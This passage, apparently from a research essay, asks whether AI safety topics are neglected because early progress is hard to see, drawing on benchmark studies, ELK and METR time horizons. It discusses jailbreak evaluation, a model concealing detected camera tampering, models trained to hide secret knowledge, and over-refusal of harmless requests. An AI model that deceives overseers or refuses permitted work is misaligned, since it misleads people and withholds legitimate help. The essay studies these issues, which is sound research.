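If researchers follow early visible progress, the large topics should have had more of it than the small ones. Nobody has measured early progress by topic, but some indirect evidence doesn't fit this well. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika gave transparency, which is roughly interpretability, their lowest rating for tractability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) left transparency out of *Safetywashing*, their study of safety benchmarks, because the topic had no well-established ones. Interpretability, the largest safety topic, therefore grew without a common score on which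 researchers could show gains. Scalable oversight had tests on which newer models did better, yet it got a quarter as many papers.

A defender of the central claim could reply that interpretability offers another kind of progress, since a student can publish a description of what one part of one model does, much as cancer researchers in the 1980s could always sequence another gene. This reply is plausible, but it makes the central claim harder to test, because almost any popular topic will have offered something publishable.

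The small topics may be small for other reasons. Some are new, but that alone can't explain much of the gap. About 85 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count appeared in 2024 and 2025, so even a topic that started in 2024 existed when most of them were published. A better explanation is that some experiments need capable models. Testing whether a model was hiding its goals wasn't useful until models could plan well enough to hide them, so it was sensible to postpone that work.

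The counts also understate some topics. A great deal of safety research appears only as preprints, company reports or blog posts. Each paper also counts toward only one topic, although some topics are methods and others are targets. A paper on detecting signs of lying inside a model might count as interpretability, so the 34 papers on scheming and deception aren't all the research on the subject.

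The histories of particular targets show more about causes than the totals do.

### Adversarial robustness attracted researchers without much progress

In a standard version of the adversarial robustness problem, an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice the change, but it can make a model misclassify the image.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of considerable effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated it among the least neglected problems in 2022. From 2020 to 2022 it was the largest safety topic at the three conferences, even though those totals leave out most of the work on image classifiers, which belongs to the separate reliability class.

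Slow progress on adversarial robustness, an important target, didn't drive researchers away, which counts against the central claim, at least in its simple form. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives some reasons for studying it anyway. Attackers may exploit a lack of robustness in real systems. People also resist adversarial attacks far better than machines do, even on tasks where machines are otherwise superhuman, so robustness measures something that ordinary accuracy misses. People's resistance to these attacks also gave researchers an independent reason to think a solution might exist.

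But the field had plenty of visible results, even while the underlying problem stayed unsolved. Researchers could publish a new attack that broke someone's defence, or a new defence that might look successful until somebody attacked it properly. They could also report small gains in the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. Apparent progress may therefore have kept them in the field, though this is a guess, because Rando and colleagues don't examine why people stayed. If it is right, a narrower version of the claim would still hold, in which researchers need gains they can publish but don't need those gains to last.

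Rando and colleagues argue that the problem became harder when the field turned to language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Early tests searched the reply for set phrases, and later ones used another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still let through harmful replies that the judge fails to detect.

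Attackers also have no natural limit, since they can write anything, hold a long conversation or, if the weights are public, retrain the model. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people still found better attacks by hand than automatic methods did. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to repeat the first team's test.

Machine unlearning shows how much easier the older problems were to state. The original task was to make a model behave as if it had never seen one particular training example, and exact solutions exist. The newer task is to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for bioweapons, without damaging the model's other knowledge of biology, and it is hard even to define success.

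Red-teaming became the second-largest topic in Silva's count even though researchers had no agreed measure for jailbreaks. Poor measurement seems to have held back progress on this target without reducing the attention it got.

Some researchers think Rando and colleagues are too pessimistic, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that the average attack may now fail more often, but argue that security depends on the worst case, and most models still produced harmful output under a determined attack. They also consider whether progress looks slow because the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones. For work aimed at scientific understanding, they advise returning to smaller, well-defined problems, where researchers can at least tell whether they are making progress.

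### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

Scores on some safety benchmarks rise even if nobody works on safety. Ren and colleagues studied how common this is. They took the scores of a group of models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores meaning safer behaviour.

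| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight, through questions on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
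| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety, deliberately or not. A company could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and appear to have made its model more honest.

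The choice of score can decide whether this happens. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome. For answers given with confidence C, of which a fraction A are right, this works out as

(A − C)² + A(1 − A).

A lower Brier score is better. Its first term measures calibration, but the second mostly rewards being right. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a score based only on the first term.

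These results matter for neglect because benchmarks whose scores rise with model ability show early progress without work aimed at them. If researchers and companies follow visible gains, they will probably favour these benchmarks over those where scores stay flat or fall. Ren and colleagues recommend the reverse. They suggest that safety researchers leave alone whatever larger models will probably fix, which applies Sutton's argument for waiting only to targets that waiting can help.

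There is some evidence that companies do favour the easy gains. BBQ tests social bias with two kinds of question. In the first, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks a person is guessing, perhaps from a stereotype. In the second, it does, and scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The BBQ paper presented the second kind as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues found that prominent developers still reported it as a safety result.

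Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, analysing 48 of the benchmarks. Overall accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. It was also often the only bias result that companies reported for recent models. BBQ is only one benchmark, though, and companies may choose it because it is familiar and cheap to run.

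Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks of the same safety property often ranked models quite differently, a problem that *Safetywashing* didn't cover. For refusal, unsafe-content detection and bias, the correlation between two tests with the same label was frequently close to zero or negative. How tests were scored predicted their agreement better than what they were supposed to measure did. Tests that used a language model to judge free-form answers tended to agree with each other, whatever their subject.

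Tests can agree weakly without being bad, because a property like bias may have several parts that needn't go together, as Desai and colleagues point out. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports this with results from eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying ability explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores, and three explained 77 per cent. One of the three was how strict a model was about refusing requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model that scored as safer on one test tended to score as less useful on another.

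*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three benchmarks for agents, which act through software tools, on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst for recognising that a harmless record was harmless. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether models can tell if recorded behaviour was unsafe. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models evaluated.

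Wang and colleagues also show how a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

Researchers therefore do lack agreement on how to measure much of safety, and this explains the confusion better than discouragement does. People have created safety benchmarks anyway, but without that agreement their efforts don't easily build on one another, because a gain on one test of refusal or bias may not appear on the next.

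### Eliciting what a model knows but doesn't say

Suppose an AI system that predicts what a security camera will show has detected that a thief replaced the camera's picture with a recording. If someone asks whether the valuables are safe, the system could report what it has detected, or it could give the answer that a person watching the screen would believe. During training, people reward the answers they think are right. Where people can judge correctly, both ways of answering earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the honest one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an introduction for general readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip.

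The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" and considered it central to alignment. In early 2022 it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that might solve it. There was no benchmark; according to the centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants described a strategy, and judges looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the strategy would produce a model that answered wrongly despite knowing the right answer. To win at least $5,000, a strategy had to survive every counterexample the centre had already published.

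In one of those severe counterexamples, the tampering is so thorough that no later human investigation could reveal it. In another, the model can work out what its questioner will believe before it has worked out the truth. The centre said that its rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion. Still, the prizes rewarded partial progress, since a winner only had to force the judges to think of a new counterexample.

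The centre received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The judges were pleased with the quality of the proposals, but most explored approaches the centre had already considered. This case is a fair test of whether early failure ends interest in a target, because many people had tried and the problem was still open.

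In December 2022, Burns and colleagues cited the centre's report in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and presented a way to look for truth inside a model without labelled answers. Their method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that is logically consistent between a claim and its denial. A year later, Mallen and colleagues (2023) introduced a purpose-built test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, training models to give wrong answers although they still had the right ones. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes, which are simple classifiers, could recover the right answers from those models' internal activity. *Split Personality Training* takes another approach and trains a second personality into the model to report what it knows.

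*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced another test, a model that keeps one secret word. Methods that examined the model's inner workings could extract the word, but none was close to perfect, even on such a simple secret. A few months later, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added more kinds of secret and released three families of models as a public benchmark. *MechELK* (2026) used the quirky models as one of its tests, but a single reuse is only a small sign of adoption.

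The lack of a measure fits this history best. In 2022 people could argue about whether a strategy would work but couldn't run it and get a score. Researchers got around this by planting the hidden knowledge in the model themselves, so they could check each answer. Work became more experimental once they could check answers this way.

However, these tests are proxies for the original problem. The centre worried about knowledge that people couldn't verify with any feasible amount of effort, whereas a planted secret is chosen so that the experimenter can verify it. A method might find secret words reliably and still fail when a model understands the world in a way that people don't. Researchers may have moved to a problem that is easier to study. Still, a method that can't find one hidden word is unlikely to do better on the harder problem, so the easier tests can at least rule methods out.

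Specialised support also makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the quirky models, and the 2025 benchmark came out of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. Funders who care about a target can keep people working on it without quick results, as with the Viral Cancer Program. Without that support, disappointment after the prize might have had more effect.

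### Effects after deployment

Testing a model before its release isn't enough to show researchers how millions of people will use it or how it will affect them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for research on such effects among 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

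They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety or reliability research, then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as "clinician", "persuasion" and "misinformation". Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers contained any of them. None of the papers on behavioural effects covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI systems, although lawsuits had already made both a public concern.

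These keywords are a rough guide. They include papers that test a model on invented questions for clinicians, with no information about actual patients, and miss studies of real conversations whose abstracts lack the right words. Silva's figures address deployment more directly and show a similar gap. Only 0.8 per cent of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, while 94 per cent used automatic scores.

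Part of the gap depends on what people call safety. In Silva's data, about 200 ethics papers (4.8 per cent) drew on deployed systems, compared with fewer than 20 safety papers. Silva's main concern is racism. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities, although some safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, have harmed speakers of African American English. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the classification puts most research on social bias under ethics. Others are therefore studying some of the harms that safety researchers overlook, though not necessarily enough.

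Strauss and colleagues mainly blame access and incentives for the shortage of deployment research. Companies have the conversation records, incident reports and internal monitoring results, while outsiders have to rely on press reports, a few released collections of chats and whatever they can learn by questioning the models. Companies also have little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue them. Discouraging early results don't explain the shortage, because a first look at good data on how people use a model would almost certainly find something worth publishing.

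Comparing companies with universities helps separate the two causes. If access were the only obstacle, companies should publish relatively more than universities on these subjects.

| Subject of paper | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
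| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall, but nearly six times as many on medicine and almost seven times as many on misinformation. The exception is accuracy, where the companies almost matched the universities, and customers notice when a product makes things up. We would expect this pattern if companies study the effects that matter to their sales, and it agrees with what developers' employees told Reuel and colleagues. But the numbers are small, and companies may do unpublished research on the other subjects.

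Incentives seem to explain the companies' silence, and limited access explains much of what the universities can't do. Strauss and colleagues suggest that concern with existential risk has also led researchers to look for danger in the model itself and pay less attention to how companies use it. Researchers with that concern would say they are giving more effort to the more important problem, which isn't neglect if the word means giving a target less attention than it merits.

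Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give accredited researchers access to usage records, with legal safeguards for both sides. This would also test whether lack of access explains the shortage of studies on deployed AI. When AlphaFold2 supplied missing protein structures, basic research on those proteins increased. If studies of deployed AI increased just as quickly once the records were available, the earlier shortage would have had little to do with difficulty or lack of interest.

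### Whether safety evaluations are systematically starved

Safety research as a whole isn't short of newcomers or citations, and its share of conference papers has grown more than tenfold since 2020 in Silva's data. Whether 6 or 8 per cent is enough depends on how important safety is compared with the rest of AI, which paper counts don't measure.

The three conferences accepted about 19 times as many papers on interpretability as on scheming and deception, a gap large enough to need an explanation. If effort should be proportional to importance times tractability, interpretability would have to score about 19 times higher on that product. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated each factor only from one to three, so the largest possible ratio is nine, and they rated honest AI as equally important as transparency and more tractable. Their ratings weren't meant for such arithmetic, honesty isn't quite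 the same target as scheming, and the true gap is smaller if many papers on deception count as interpretability. Even so, the gap would have to shrink a great deal before the ratings could account for it.

Early failure may contribute to gaps like this one, but each of the four histories has a better explanation. Researchers kept working on adversarial robustness through a decade of disappointing results. They also kept working on eliciting latent knowledge after a contest that nobody fully won, and the problem became easier to study once they had a way to check the answers. Work on refusal and bias is scattered because researchers disagree about how to measure them, and a lack of data and incentives has limited research on deployed systems. There is good evidence that *some* safety evaluations get too little attention, but not that a lack of early progress systematically causes this neglect.

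These histories, like those of the four benchmarks, leave out targets that researchers dropped early. Scheming may soon provide a better test. Models are now capable enough for the experiments, and researchers have built some of the tools. If researchers were sensibly waiting for capable models and tools, the number of papers on scheming should rise quickly over the next few conferences. If the number stays low even though the tools work and scheming still matters, waiting will no longer be a good explanation.

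## Scoring tests so that small progress shows

A scoring rule can make real progress on a hard target look like none. Suppose each task on a benchmark has ten steps, and a system gets credit only if it completes all ten. A system that succeeds at each step half the time will complete 0.5¹⁰ of the tasks, or about 0.1 per cent. If a new method raises the success rate per step to 70 per cent, the share of completed tasks rises to only 2.8 per cent, which still looks like failure. Scoring each step separately would show the rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

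A smaller gain could disappear. At 60 per cent per step, a system would still fail all 100 tasks more than half the time. Its makers would have improved on the old method but have no result to publish.

The same arithmetic can later make progress look sudden. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises whole-task success from 35 to 90 per cent. This may partly explain why Ott and colleagues found many benchmarks where the best score stayed nearly flat and then jumped late. But we don't know how many of them used all-or-nothing scoring.

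These figures assume that each step is independent of the others. In practice, a system that fails at step three may never reach step four. In that case, a benchmark maker can count the steps completed before the first failure. The average is 1.0 out of ten when the success rate per step is 50 per cent and 2.3 when it is 70 per cent, so this score still shows the improvement.

### How many questions a small gain needs

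Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a system that gets a share p of n questions right. For a score near 50 per cent, that is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.7 points with 5,000. On the smaller test, researchers could not tell a real gain of 3 points from luck.

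Comparing two systems takes more questions than these figures suggest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each system would need about 39,000 questions if the two answered different ones. Systems normally answer the same questions, which greatly reduces the number needed because only the questions on which they differ matter. If they differ on 5 per cent of the questions, about 3,900 are enough. A few thousand questions can therefore reveal a small improvement to an existing system, but may not separate two very different systems with similar scores.

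Adding more questions also helps when scores are near zero. On 10,000 of the ten-step tasks, the two systems would complete about 10 and 280. But long tasks take a lot of work to write, so scoring the steps will often be less work.

### What benchmark makers advise

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside give similar advice in *Devising ML Metrics*, a post for the Center for AI Safety. They say a benchmark should reliably detect a 1 per cent improvement, which they think usually takes at least a few thousand test questions. Scores should start low, because researchers who see 90 per cent will assume there is little left to do. The first paper should include a trivial baseline and a modified method that beats it, to show that progress is possible.

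They also recommend making a benchmark easy to start using. It should come with clean, well-documented code and should not require human judges or expertise in several fields. Its makers should report as few numbers as possible, preferably a single familiar one with a clear minimum and maximum.

This advice is practitioners' untested judgement. Hendrycks helped make several well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, but he and Woodside don't compare benchmarks that followed the advice with benchmarks that didn't. Some evidence fits the advice, such as the higher citation rates of safety benchmarks whose code runs unmodified. But FrontierMath has only hundreds of problems, and leading developers still reported scores on it within weeks. ARC-AGI-3 also attracted thousands of teams, although the best systems started at almost zero. Both benchmarks had money and publicity behind them, so the advice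 may matter more for a target that nobody is promoting.

### Partial credit and continuous scores

The best evidence that scoring can hide progress comes from a debate about language models. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

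Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules caused most of these jumps. Their reasoning is the same as in the ten-step calculation, with digits in place of steps. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets all L digits of an answer right with a probability of about p^L.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how scoring affects measured progress by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest size. When they rescored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also kept the all-or-nothing scoring but added more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

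"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, and found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps in ability appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. This would be weaker evidence that the scoring produced the jumps if most of the tests used those scores anyway. But the jumps disappeared when the paper used the Brier score to rescore tests on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump.

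Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If the right answer's probability rises from 20 to 30 per cent while a wrong answer's rises from 25 to 35, the model still gets the question wrong.

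Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump, however. Wei and colleagues had already tried scores with partial credit on three tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the jumps remained. They left out two other tasks, including unscrambling words, because only an exact answer made sense for those. Du and colleagues reached a similar result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They followed models through training and measured the probability of the right answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. That probability stayed flat until the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level, then began to rise.

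*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation for some jumps. Its experiments trained the same small model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, and the split remained when the runs were scored on a continuous scale. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance that a run learned the skill rose smoothly with model size.

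Researchers who can do only one training run can easily miss an improvement. If a new method raises the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, a single run will still fail 70 per cent of the time. In ten runs each, the old method would succeed about once and the new one about three times, so the share of successful runs can also serve as a graded score.

Graded scoring can't reveal progress that isn't happening, but it helps researchers tell neglect from sensible postponement. When methods keep scoring zero on an all-or-nothing test, they may be improving unseen or not improving at all. If a graded score with plenty of questions also stays flat, researchers have a better reason to wait for new tools, although Du and colleagues' results suggest that even a long flat stretch can end abruptly.

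### A ladder of tasks from easy to hard

Benchmark makers can also keep the scoring strict and include tasks of varied difficulty, so that weak systems pass a few and strong ones don't pass them all. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, does this with tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and measures difficulty by the average time of the successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

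The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. It also isn't a strict cutoff between tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The ladder lets METR put very different models on one scale. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

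| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-4 and a model twice as good would probably both have scored about zero on a test with only eight-hour tasks. METR included short tasks too, so it could track steady progress from 2019 to 2025, as the horizon doubled about every seven months.

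The last row shows a model nearing the top of the ladder. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR can't put an upper limit on a model's ability without tasks the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In January 2026, METR had enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the larger collection was nearly saturated too, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

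METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. If this task were scored only as "useful or not", it would have the same problem as the ten-step one, because nobody could tell which model came closest.

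Testing one model on a ladder like this takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, and some of the tasks are private, so a student can't easily use it to try out an idea. Human working time is also a poor scale for a target like honesty under pressure. A benchmark maker could perhaps rank honesty questions by how much a model stands to gain from lying, but would have to check that models lie more often as that gain grows.

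### When the score improves and the target doesn't

The main objection to these methods is that an easier or smoother measure may improve while the target does not. Partial credit rewards a system for being nearly right, which may be worth nothing. Berti and colleagues give the example of adding 4,237 and 5,487, which makes 9,724. An answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

Scoring individual steps has the same weakness. Suppose a system succeeds half the time at each of nine steps and always fails at the tenth. If researchers raise its success rate on the nine easier steps to 90 per cent without improving it on the tenth, the average step score goes from 45 to 81 per cent, but the system still never completes a task. The single average that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend would hide this.

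Researchers under pressure to publish have a reason to work on those easier steps, because that raises the score soonest. Developers have similar incentives. If an honesty test gave half marks for evasive answers, a company could improve its score by training a model to dodge questions, but the model might lie as readily as before whenever it couldn't dodge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

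Graded scoring could make neglect worse. Outsiders may see a popular benchmark with rising scores and assume that the target is getting plenty of useful attention, as they might with safety benchmarks whose scores rise with general capability. A score of zero at least shows that the problem is unsolved. For some safety targets, the all-or-nothing result is also the one that matters, because an attacker needs only one working jailbreak.

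This is a good reason not to rely on a graded score alone, but strict scoring doesn't prevent the problem. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a programming contest site if they were from before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. It had probably memorised the earlier answers, so the score didn't measure programming skill even though the scoring was strict.

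Researchers can instead report both scores, using the graded one to choose between methods and the strict one to check that the gains lead to completed tasks. In the example with the hard step, if all the steps were equally difficult, we would expect an average of 81 per cent to produce about 12 completed tasks in 100. Completing none would be a clear sign that one step was preventing completion.

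### Checking what a score measures

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks and found that many benchmarks do not clearly define that property, which makes validity impossible to check. They cite an analysis that found four fairness benchmarks left terms such as "stereotype" unspecified.

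Once they have a definition, researchers can look for shortcuts. One study in the review examined a model that seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20 per cent when the researchers removed those images. Comparing a model's results on questions from before and after its training, as in the programming example, can also reveal memorised answers.

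Researchers can also check whether tests of the same property agree. Desai and colleagues found that such tests often disagreed for refusal, unsafe-content detection and bias, so a gain on one test is weak evidence that the property itself has improved.

Researchers have checked METR's time horizon unusually thoroughly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

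*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable, rising by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. The choice of tasks affects the trend more than this uncertainty does. When METR enlarged its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

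These checks suggest that METR's measure can show whether models are improving, but they don't establish how well the models would do at ordinary work. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs, and that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures.

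Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If the gap is widening, the proxy is improving faster than the target. But Naam worked out the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, and the companies may define tasks and success differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The most direct check is to give models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The six included the two models that top Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results, so leading a benchmark index evidently doesn't guarantee work that meets an employer's standard. The tasks come from a single organisation, and models might do better elsewhere.

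Safety scores can rarely be checked against real outcomes, since nobody wants to wait for a serious deception to find out whether an honesty score predicted it. Researchers could instead train several versions of a model to lie more or less often and see whether a new score ranks them correctly. The quirky models and the models with secret words already allow a similar check of methods for eliciting hidden knowledge. A score that failed to rank such models correctly wouldn't be worth improving, though one that succeeded might still miss lies that models weren't trained to tell.

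## Prizes, regular contests and funding as ways to redirect research

A good scoring method can detect small gains on a hard target, but only once somebody is working on it. Organisers and funders can make the early period, before any gains appear, easier for researchers. A regular contest gives entrants an audience even in years when nobody makes progress, and a prize adds money or recognition. Long grants let researchers go several years without results, while targeted grants pay them to work on a subject the funder chooses. AI systems can now also attempt problems that nobody wants to risk a career on.

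Prizes, regular contests and funding could each interrupt the loop in which poor first results lead to few papers and few newcomers. But a topic can attract many researchers and still not advance, and most of the evidence covers either participation or progress, not both.

### CASP's flat years and sudden jumps

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well people can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but haven't published. The organisers release the sequences, and entrants usually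 have three weeks to submit predictions, or 72 hours if they run an automatic server. Independent assessors, who don't know who made which prediction, compare the predictions with the laboratory results. The organisers then publish everything and hold a conference.

Entrants can't memorise the answers, which aren't public yet. The main score, GDT_TS, also gives partial credit. It takes one atom from each amino acid, finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages. If 25 per cent of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 50 per cent within 2 and all of them within 4, the prediction scores about 69. A random prediction scores 20 to 30. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right, and a score above 90 means the prediction is about as accurate as an experiment.

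The organisers' reports on each round give these figures:

| Year | Entrants | Predictions for single proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 35 groups | Close to random for proteins unlike any with a known structure |
| 2006 | 253 groups | No detectable overall advance on such proteins since 2004 |
| 2018 | 98 groups with 185 methods | Best predictions for the hardest proteins score above 60 |
| 2020 | 97 groups with 215 methods | Best predictions for the hardest proteins score about 85 |
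| 2024 | 110 groups with 200 methods | Almost no further change |

The apparent fall in entrants after 2006 may come from a change in counting, since the later reports list groups and methods separately.

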